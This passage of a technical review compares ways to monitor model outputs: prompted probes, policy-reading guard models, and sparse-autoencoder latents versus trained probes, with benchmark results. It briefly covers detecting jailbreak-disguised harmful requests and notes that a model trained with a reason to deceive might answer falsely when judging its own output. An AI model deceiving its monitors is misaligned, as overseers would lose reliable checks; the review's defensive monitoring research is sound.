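| --- | --- |
| Enough compute to prompt the model, little or no labelled data | Zero-shot prompting |
| Enough compute to prompt the model, plenty of labelled data | Prompted probing |
| Too little compute for prompts, but enough to train an SAE, and plenty of labelled data | SAE probe |
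| Too little compute for either | Raw probe, with as much labelled data as possible |

Tillman and Mossing think they probably underestimated zero-shot prompting, because they put little work into the prompts and did not try a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that an operator with many labels for a common concept should consider fine-tuning.

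They also warn that if training had given a model a reason to deceive, asking it to judge its own output could trigger false answers. A raw probe avoids this risk because it doesn't ask the model anything.

### Sharing one reading among many concepts

The position of the question in the prompt greatly affects how much computation is needed. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a question placed before the passage changes the activations for the whole passage, and the model has to process the passage again for each concept. If the question comes only after the passage, the model can process the passage once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every question.

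Let G be the compute needed to generate the chat in the first place and R(n) the compute needed to read n tokens. For N concepts, a passage of L tokens, and questions with p tokens before the passage and s tokens after it, the totals are roughly

```
question before and after:  G + N × R(p + L + s)
question after only:        G + R(L) + N × R(s)
```

For a 1,000-token passage, 20 concepts and 30-token suffixes, the first design processes 20 × 1,030 = 20,600 tokens beyond the original chat, ignoring p, which is small. The second processes 1,000 + 20 × 30 = 1,600, about 13 times fewer, and each extra concept adds only 30. With a 50-token passage, the totals are 1,600 and 650, so the reduction is much smaller. Tillman and Mossing found that prompted probes were almost as accurate when the question came only at the end, and they used that version in their main experiments.

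Long descriptions take less computation when they come before the passage. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, count 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, which is about 4,000 tokens. Putting 20 policies of that length after a 1,000-token passage would mean processing 81,000 tokens for each passage. If the policies come first, the operator can process each one once and store the result permanently, because its text is the same for every passage. The model then processes each passage once per policy, which takes 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 tokens.

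If all the rules were in one prompt, the model would need to read the passage only once. But language models seem to make more mistakes when they judge many rules together, which is one reason several groups have trained models specially for the task.

### Guard models that read a written policy

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. Older guard models detect only a fixed list of categories, which doesn't help an airline that wants to stop its chatbot from offering refunds. Several guard models released since 2025 take a written policy as part of their input. Training them requires many labelled examples, but an operator can then add a new concept without labelling any.

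Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built such a guard in *DynaGuard*. They wrote about 500 rules by hand and, with help from language models, expanded these to 5,000 and combined them into 40,000 policies. GPT-4o labelled each training dialogue one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules best. DynaGuard was then trained to judge all the rules together. On a separate handmade test, the 8-billion-parameter version scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, while Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, reached an F1 of only 13.1%. DynaGuard's F1 was only 1.3 points lower when it answered immediately than when it reasoned first.

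OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open reasoning models that also take a policy as input. In one test, each model received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, against 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Because a single error counts as a failure, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would score only 46.3% if there were ten policies and its errors were independent. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models.

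Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to read a policy and a text and answer with a single token. They trained it on policies that contradict each other, so that the same text counts as hate speech under one and not under another. A model can't get such examples right by learning what hate speech usually looks like. They report these F1 scores on held-out texts and policies:

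| Concept | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

The two lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that released CoPE. The policies used in training and testing covered the same seven subject areas. On an outside hate speech benchmark, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%. These figures apply only to carefully worded policies, because the researchers rewrote each policy until two versions of it led to nearly the same labels.

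GPT-4o's score of 30% on harassment comes from a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%. This need not conflict with Tillman and Mossing's finding that GPT-4o was a strong baseline for harassment, because they measured AUROC, and a model can rank texts well while outputting "Yes" far too rarely. This is a good reason to use the difference in logits rather than the answer itself.

An operator who relies on a written policy also needs to know whether the guard uses it. Sadhu and colleagues found that the output of the guard models they tested barely changed when the rule was deleted or replaced. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar test on policy-reading guards. They took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. The verdict changed for 36% of the texts with DynaGuard-8B, 64% with the general-purpose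 model Qwen3-4B, and 82% when Qwen reasoned first. Qwen without reasoning had an F1 of only 27% with the full policy, so the deletion may not have caused some of its "safe" verdicts. Reordering the rules alone also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

Reasoning helps, but it is slow. Li and colleagues' own guard replaces the written reasoning with ten vectors that the model feeds back to itself, and runs about 11 times faster than Qwen with reasoning. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their benchmarks. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can limit its written reasoning to the policies it predicts will be hard, and *SingGuard* (2026) also makes the reasoning optional.

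Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a smaller guard, *Shieldstral*, which has 3 billion parameters and compares the logits of "yes" and "no" after a single question. The model they started from never flagged anything, so they trained it on about 54 million samples. On their own test of unfamiliar categories, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which writes out long reasoning. Shieldstral's prompt puts the question before the text, so the model has to process the text again for each concept.

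Majumdar and colleagues independently tested several of these approaches on real Bluesky posts, many of them with images. They labelled 4,000 posts by hand, including a random sample of 1,000 in which 2.7% broke the policy. The results below are for the random sample, with the full written policy in the prompt.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
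| Gemma 4 (31B) | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts. A higher threshold might have removed many of these false alarms, but the result is still far from 91.3%, probably because the sample contained so few violations. Llama Guard 4 did even worse with its built-in categories (0.14), and even when given the Bluesky policy, it did worse than Llama 4 Scout, the model it came from. Both guards therefore did worse than general-purpose models given the policy.

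With only a short definition of each category, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Replacing the rules with ten typical examples per category gave Gemini 3.5 an F1 of 0.59, which is not a real difference from its score with the rules, given only about 27 violations in the sample. The examples also made Gemma 4 more than six times slower. They came from Bluesky's past decisions, and the researchers disagreed with about 16% of the ones they checked, so better examples might have helped more.

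### From a description to a small detector

Even when it reuses computation across prompts, a prompted model has to process some tokens for each pair of concept and passage. If a method instead read a concept's description once and produced the weights of a small detector, running that detector would take as little compute as running a probe.

Building classifiers from descriptions already works for images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which encodes images and texts as vectors so that matching pairs are close together. The vector for a class description can then serve as w in a linear classifier on image vectors, and the system computes it only once. In *Text2Model*, Amosy, Volk and colleagues (2022) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model, to turn class descriptions into classifiers for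 images, 3D point clouds and human actions. They also found that existing vision and language models handle descriptions of what a class lacks poorly. That weakness would be a problem for monitoring policies, which often depend on exceptions.

There is very little comparable work on monitoring text. The closest is *HyperDAS* (2025), which uses a hypernetwork to find the directions in a language model's activations that match a phrase such as "the country a city is in". But it is designed to change what the model does, and the hypernetwork has to process the activations for each new input, so it doesn't produce a small detector that can run by itself.

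Other methods generate training examples from the concept's name. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent writes pairs of sentences that differ only in the named concept and computes a difference in means. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a semi-automatic way to have a language model build a labelled dataset that can be used to train probes on any model. Both are faster versions of the synthetic-data recipe and share its weaknesses, including the cases it misses.

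### Labelling data and checking alarms

A prompted model can also label real traffic to train a probe, which avoids the artificial style of generated examples. The difficulty is finding enough positive examples. If 0.5% of the lamp shop's replies contain wiring advice, asking a model about 2,000 random past replies would find about ten. The shop's wiring latent fired in 1,900 of 50,000 past replies. If those 1,900 include 60% of the 250 replies with wiring advice, asking the model about all 1,900 would find 150. The shop should still label some random replies as well, because otherwise the probe would never train on advice that the latent misses.

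As in distillation, the probe will learn the model's consistent mistakes. A test set labelled by the same model won't reveal them, so someone has to check at least part of it by hand.

The prompted model can also check the replies that a cheaper monitor flags. The shop could lower its probe's threshold to flag 400 replies a day instead of 40, have the language model score those 400, and send the 40 highest-scoring replies to the staff. The language model would read only 1% of the traffic, so the shop could afford a long policy and a reasoning model. OpenAI does something similar internally, using smaller classifiers to choose what its reasoning model reads. The language model can remove the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch wiring advice that the probe didn't flag.

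## How accurately dictionary latents detect concepts compared with trained probes

Choosing a latent by its caption requires no labels, but it may reduce accuracy. In early 2025, Wu and colleagues measured this loss in AXBENCH by testing latents, probes and a prompted language model on the same labelled texts. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer from Neuronpedia's captions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had about 72 test examples, including hard negatives.

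### Latents chosen by their captions

The caption-based detector used the latent that the caption described, while SAE-A used the latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 training examples. The results for seven of the methods were as follows.

| Method | Labels used | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 144 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
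| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | none | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labels (SAE-A) | 144 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 144 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| LAT | none, but half the texts were positive | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| Latent chosen by its caption | none | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

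Choosing the latent with labels instead of by its caption raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Both detectors are single latents from the same dictionary, so the difference of 0.22 estimates how much AUROC is lost by having no labels. Training a linear probe on the raw activations added only another 0.02. In this test, a single latent was usually good enough, but choosing by caption often selected the wrong one.

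A latent that doesn't fire on a passage gives it a score of zero, which helps to interpret these figures. If a latent fires on a share s of the positive passages and on none of the negative ones, the silent positives tie with all the negatives, and

AUROC = s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.5 + s/2

An AUROC of 0.695 therefore corresponds to a latent that fires on 39% of positives and nothing else, and 0.917 to one that fires on 83%. But 0.695 is an average over many concepts, and it would be the same if 39% of the latents were perfect and the rest were no better than chance. In that case, an operator could learn a lot about whether a latent works by trying it on a few fresh sentences.

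In their second test, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% of the passages were positive, and measured F1. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the latents chosen by caption still did poorly. This gives little support to the idea that a latent with a low AUROC could still make a useful monitor by almost never firing on harmless text, so that its few alarms were right. An operator without any labels would probably get worse results, because Wu and colleagues used labels to set each method's threshold to maximise F1.

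The gap of 0.22 depends on the captions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini wrote most of them, and the captions also defined the concepts. If a caption misdescribed its latent, the test texts matched the caption and the latent failed on them. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the captions, because they tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Captions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably narrow the gap, since they did much better than GPT-4o mini's in He and colleagues' tests. An operator can also reject a latent that fails on new sentences, whereas AXBENCH kept every latent it sampled.

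AXBENCH took its concepts from the dictionary, so every concept had a latent whose caption matched it exactly. An operator who wants to detect leaked passwords may not find such a latent.

The captions were less reliable for the larger model. Latents chosen by caption averaged 0.745 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.645 on Gemma-2-9B, while those chosen with labels averaged about 0.92 on both. Wu and colleagues list about 16,000 latents in the smaller model's dictionary and about 131,000 in the larger model's. The drop may occur because latents in a bigger dictionary are narrower than their captions suggest, but this is only a guess, since the models and layers also differ.

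For an operator without labels, the main alternative to a latent is a prompted language model, which scored 0.929. It scored this high despite many ties, which arose because it rated how strongly each passage expressed the concept as 0, 1 or 2. The test was somewhat biased towards the model because the positive passages were generated by another prompt that used the same description. Even so, its lead of 0.23 over the latent is large. The latent needs far less computation.

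The word-count classifier did about as well as a latent chosen with labels, which is a reason to be careful with small differences near the top of the table. Wu and colleagues explain that the classifier exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. There were apparently too few hard negatives to lower its score, so AXBENCH can't show whether the probes learned more than vocabulary.

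Wu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they pooled the token scores by maximum or by mean, but this matters less here because Goldberg and colleagues found that the two rules worked about equally well for latents on text. The test also used the same rule for both kinds of latent, so the choice of rule is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.22 between them.

Generated examples are cheap enough to train a whole dictionary of directions. Wu and colleagues generated training data for each of the roughly 16,000 captions in a Gemma Scope dictionary and fitted a direction to each one. At under a cent per concept, the data would cost about $140. The resulting dictionary is as large and as easy to search as an SAE's, but each direction is trained to match its caption. An operator can also add a concept later without retraining the other directions.

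### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Captions matter less to an operator who already has labels and can train a classifier on either latents or raw activations. Latents could plausibly work better, because if a concept depends on only a few of them, a probe restricted to those has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help most when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data.

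The study used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions were easy, such as whether the text contained a certain phrase, and others were hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implied another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The dictionary probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents. The classifiers trained on raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

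Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have been misleading. Suppose two probes both have a true AUROC of 0.90 on some dataset, and each test score has an independent random error of about 0.02. The higher of the two scores would average about 0.911, so adding the second probe would seem to improve AUROC by 0.011 even though it is no better than the first.

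Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded only that method's score on the test data. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test scores measures how much an operator would gain from having SAE probes available.

With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was selected through validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The conclusion was the same under the harder conditions.

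| Condition | What varied | Result of adding SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce labels | from 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | from 5% to 95% positives | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | from 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | logistic regression on raw activations did at least as well on average |
| Shifted inputs | eight datasets with altered test texts | SAE probes often did worse |

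The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the best method can't be identified from validation data with wrong labels or unshifted texts. In the other conditions, SAE probes were chosen on up to 40 datasets but didn't raise the average. Latents can still work better on individual datasets, so an operator who already has a dictionary loses little by including an SAE probe among the candidates.

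### Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

A single latent can help when labels are wrong, as it did on CoLA, a real dataset of English sentences marked as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. One latent from the million-latent dictionary fired on ungrammatical text. On the mislabelled sentences, it did better than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations.

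The single latent did better on the mislabelled sentences, probably because it has only a threshold to fit and so can't learn the labellers' mistakes. The three detectors were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. It is better suited to finding labels that may be wrong than to replacing the probe.

Another latent separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop, while the human ones tended to end in a space. The latent revealed this flaw in the data, which would distort any classifier's results. Kantamneni and colleagues could have found the flaw without an SAE, because logistic regression applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text also gave its highest scores to punctuation.

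A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French translations, which were among the shifted inputs. This drop matters for companies with customers in several languages. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

They also checked whether SAE probes failed on shifted inputs because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, OpenAI's o1 ranked eight latents by the relevance of their captions. Reducing the probe to the most relevant latent raised its AUROC on shifted inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the main problem seems to be that the relevant latents, like the one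 for living rooms, did not generalize to the shifted inputs.

### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

Most of the datasets above are not about safety. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful user requests, which many operators care about. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

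The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. Some harmful prompts had jailbreaks added. Other prompts had added instructions that made the request innocuous, such as asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions, such as putting the text in capitals, so a classifier that had memorised the jailbreaks and instructions in the training set would fail on them.

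A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect on these test prompts, while the best single latent, chosen with labels, did clearly worse. Since the public dictionary had not been trained on the chat model's own replies, the researchers fine-tuned it on chat data. The best latent improved and in some cases came close to the probe, but never matched it. Classifiers with five or more latents were almost perfect on prompts like those in training, but their performance dropped more than the raw probe's on the new prompts, although Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

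A probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did slightly worse than one on the originals, so part of the gap comes from relevant information that the SAE discarded. The rest may arise because Gemma represents harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, which a probe can combine but a few latents can't. Or Gemma may have a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the raw probe also benefited from a correction to the data that the researchers might not have made without an SAE. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the best latents was just responding to question marks. The researchers then removed such formatting differences, although the punctuation example suggests that they could have found the problem in other ways.

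In a comment below the post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. He expects that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. He thinks the test would be fairer if a person used the captions to choose which latents to include. This is a good objection to broad conclusions about SAEs, but it matters less to an operator choosing a monitor, because if a linear probe catches disguised requests and a few latents miss some of them, for whatever reason, the probe is the better detector.

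### Studies in which SAE probes won

The idea that latents might make better classifiers had some early support. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary work at Anthropic and asked readers to treat it like an informal talk at a lab meeting. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes had a slight advantage in that work at detecting misuse related to biology.

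Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this comparison used a single dataset and that the raw probe may have been at a disadvantage. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on each latent's maximum over the tokens of a prompt, and trained the raw probe on the maximum of each entry of the activation vectors. A single entry usually has no meaning of its own, so taking the maximum of each one separately can destroy information that the probe needs.

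Suppose a concept is present when h₁ − h₂ is large. One prompt has two tokens with activations (5, 5) and (3, 1), and another has (5, 5) and (1, 1). The latent max(0, h₁ − h₂) has a maximum of 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so it separates them. Taking the maximum of each activation entry across tokens gives (5, 5) for both prompts, so no classifier using only those maxima can tell them apart.

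Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much pooling mattered by comparing SAE probes with raw probes in three ways.

| SAE probe | Raw probe | SAE probe wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% of datasets |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen by validation | Last token or attention probe, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

The SAE probe looked about nine times as successful when it alone could use the whole text, but letting the raw probe use the whole text too removed more than half of the SAE probe's wins. The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so each is based on few wins, although the paper mentions 60 datasets.

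The same problem affects *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), in which Gallifant, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma 2's latents to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. For each latent, they summed its values over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these ones and zeros reached an average F1 above 0.8, and above 0.85 with the 9-billion-parameter models. It beat a weighted word-count classifier and a probe on raw activations.

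In Gallifant and colleagues' comparison, the raw probe read only the last token, while the SAE classifier used every token. Smith and colleagues found that this choice made little difference for detecting harmful intent, which the last tokens of the prompt seem to summarise. It could matter a lot for a long text with one toxic sentence. Gallifant and colleagues also left out fine-tuned models, which they considered less interpretable. Their results show that latents can support good safety classifiers, but not that latents are better inputs than raw activations. Rounding the latents to ones and zeros doesn't seem to explain the SAE classifier's performance, since it gave no significant benefit when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

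### The Rakuten filter

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a personal-data filter that Goodfire built for Rakuten in 2025. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but it compared the probes with strong alternatives and reported where those did better.

Goodfire compared SAE probes, raw probes, attention probes on both kinds of input, and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. It tested them on synthetic messages like those in training, on a mixture closer to real traffic, and on real messages from Rakuten's users. The main measure was recall for whole items, such as a complete address. A prediction counted as an exact match if it marked exactly the right tokens, and as a partial match if it covered at least half of them.

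SAE probes had the highest recall on real messages, and their recall dropped much less from synthetic to real data than that of the raw probes. Attention probes came between the two, even after extensive tuning. This result is harder to dismiss than the earlier ones because attention probes removed most of the SAE advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

The fine-tuned DeBERTa equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones, though it is considerably smaller than the Llama 3.1 8B sidecar. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues for probes because an operator can add another one at almost no running cost and without affecting those already in use. Extending a fine-tuned model means training it further, which may worsen its performance on existing tasks, or running a second model. This argument is sound for an operator with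 many concepts to monitor, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations.

Goodfire also compared the SAE probe with prompted language models. At comparable accuracy, the probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and 1/500 as much as Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025. Goodfire notes that probes trained on raw activations from the same sidecar model would save just as much.

Prompting Llama 3.1 8B gave an F1 of 51%, against 96% for the SAE probe on the same model's activations. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the activations contain information that is hard to extract by prompting. That is probably true, but the probe, unlike the prompted model, had also trained on many labelled examples, so some of the difference must come from learning exactly what counts as an address and where it begins and ends. In AXBENCH, where the task was only to judge whole passages, a prompted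 language model came within about 0.01 AUROC of the linear probes.

### Why the Rakuten result differs

Goodfire was surprised that SAE probes beat raw probes and offered four possible reasons. The other studies allow at least a rough check of these reasons.

Goodfire suspects that the shift from synthetic to real data was larger than the shifts in earlier studies. It may well have been, but the SAE probes already led on the training distribution in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting. The shift can't have caused that lead, though it may have widened it. None of the other studies tested a shift from synthetic to real data. Raw probes did better on the changes of language and new jailbreaks that they did test.

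The small size of Goodfire's dictionary seems a weak explanation for its SAE probes' advantage over raw probes. Its SAE had eight latents per model dimension, compared with the 32 that Goodfire says was usual in earlier work. Goodfire argues that larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower latents, which generalise worse when training data are limited. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference, and their smallest dictionary, with only about 4.6 latents per dimension, gave SAE probes no advantage with ordinary or mislabelled data. Goodfire's own Japanese SAE also beat the raw probe with 32 latents per dimension, although it used a different version of Llama. Dictionary size could still matter for shifted inputs, which Kantamneni and colleagues tested only with a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

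Latents may compare better with trained probes when they classify tokens instead of whole texts. The other studies can't rule this out, because they gave each text a single score. A name or phone number occupies a few adjacent tokens, and some latents may fire on exactly those. Smith and colleagues note that the few clear successes of SAEs tended to involve fairly simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). They also read Kantamneni and colleagues' results as showing that SAE probes did best when the dictionary had one highly relevant latent. Personal data seems closer to these cases than harmful intent does.

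**Japanese text** is the best-supported explanation. In English alone, the raw probes were no worse than the SAE probes on the training distribution, in line with the mostly English studies. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese, but Goodfire trained its SAE on both Japanese and English text. This explanation is compatible with the living-room latent and Tillman and Mossing's results, where latents did badly in new languages, because those probes had trained only on English. Goodfire's probes had examples in both languages and didn't need to transfer from one to the other. Gallifant and colleagues also got their best results on toxic text when they trained on the language they tested.

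The type of classifier may also have mattered. Goodfire used a random forest for the SAE probe and boosted trees for the raw probe because each worked best for that probe. Both methods use decision trees, which usually split on one input at a time. If a concept depends on h₁ − h₂, a tree on raw activations needs many splits to approximate that difference, while a tree on latents needs only one if a latent already computes it. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which doesn't have this problem, and found it no better, so this limitation can't be the full explanation. But when Goodfire tested the effect of wrong labels, it used random forests for almost all the probes. The advantage it reports for SAE probes in that test, even in English, may partly reflect a poor choice of classifier for raw activations.

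An operator in Goodfire's position should therefore try both kinds of probe on a sample of real messages. For most other tasks, a raw probe is the better default because it doesn't require an SAE.

### Benchmarks and newer dictionaries

Most of these studies used dictionaries from 2024, and better ones might change the results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found that the latents of newer designs worked slightly better in probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Small improvements are hard to detect because existing benchmarks are poor at separating good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

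*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures. It repeated each measurement with different random seeds, followed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) through training, and tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Two measures, which test whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, failed badly. In some settings their scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

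The most reliable measure was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. It is the accuracy of a probe trained on the best one or few latents, chosen with labels. When Chanin repeated the measurement on the same SAE, the accuracy varied by only 0.001 to 0.002. With an older version that uses five datasets, the accuracy of the best single latent varied by 0.009, so two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable from one run of each.

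Even the better measure ranked similar SAEs inconsistently. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points, a different variant scored highest on the 16-latent probe each time. On the artificial data, a related test with 16 latents gave almost every trained SAE an accuracy above 0.99, even though the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier with 16 latents can apparently compensate for rather inaccurate latents, which helps an operator who has labels. But a high score for such a classifier does not prove that any single latent would be a good detector.

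The audit mainly affects claims that a new type of dictionary is better. It doesn't undermine the comparisons between latents and raw probes, because those use labelled test data and some of the gaps are much larger than the noise. Two other papers tested new dictionary methods on the same 113 tasks and report no clear gain in detection. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes ConSDL, a dictionary method that finds more consistent concepts when training is repeated. With the best one or five latents, ConSDL performed close to the strongest SAEs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a modified training objective with the standard one on a small model, Pythia-160M, and found no improvement with one, two or five latents.

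Chanin also cites a more troubling 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on caption scores and sparse probing. If this holds up, a latent chosen with labels may succeed more because it was picked from thousands of candidates than because of what the SAE learned. A good caption score would also be weaker evidence that a latent represents a real concept.

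The audit also tested single latents on 113 tasks that didn't come from a dictionary. With a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the best latent for each task averaged 76% accuracy, and the best five together averaged 80%. These figures aren't directly comparable with AXBENCH's average AUROC of 0.917 for latents chosen with labels, but they suggest that AXBENCH was easier for single latents because it drew its concepts from the captions. Single latents can also fall short of probes outside language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation tests for it.

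## Which concepts a dictionary contains and which it misses

An operator can find a detector for a concept in a dictionary only if the dictionary contains that concept. Sometimes the dictionary has no latent for it, as with private data in seq2feature. In other cases, a latent covers only part of the concept or also responds to things that often occur with it. These failures have different causes, and a larger dictionary reduces some and worsens others.

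### Rare concepts

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favours those that lower the average loss most. A latent for something that occurs once in ten million tokens barely lowers that average. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect using three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of March 2024.

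To find out whether a dictionary contained a concept, the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a caption for each latent, and a person judged whether any caption picked out the concept specifically. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The test may have missed a few, because a latent with a bad caption counted as absent.

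Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The chance that a dictionary contained a concept depended on how often the word appeared in the training text. It reached 50% at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

where a live latent is one that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The last column below applies this rule to their three dictionaries.

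| Latents | Share that never fired | Live latents | Word frequency for a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

If advice on wiring a lamp appears once every two million tokens, the middle one of these dictionaries would probably have a latent for it, but the smallest would probably not. If the rule also holds for much smaller dictionaries, which they did not test, one with 16,384 latents would tend to contain only concepts that appear at least once every 16,000 tokens or so. Many of the studies described earlier used dictionaries of about that size.

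Templeton and colleagues would expect a dictionary to need about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. It would also need more training text. The SAEs in the *SAEBench* collection were trained on 500 million tokens, which more likely than not would contain no example of such a concept.

The rule comes from single words, so it applies less directly to harassment, which people can express in many ways. It also doesn't show whether a concept must appear often in the SAE's training text or in the language model's, because the two were very similar. The language model had learned all of the boroughs, so the SAE seems to have been the limit in that case, at least.

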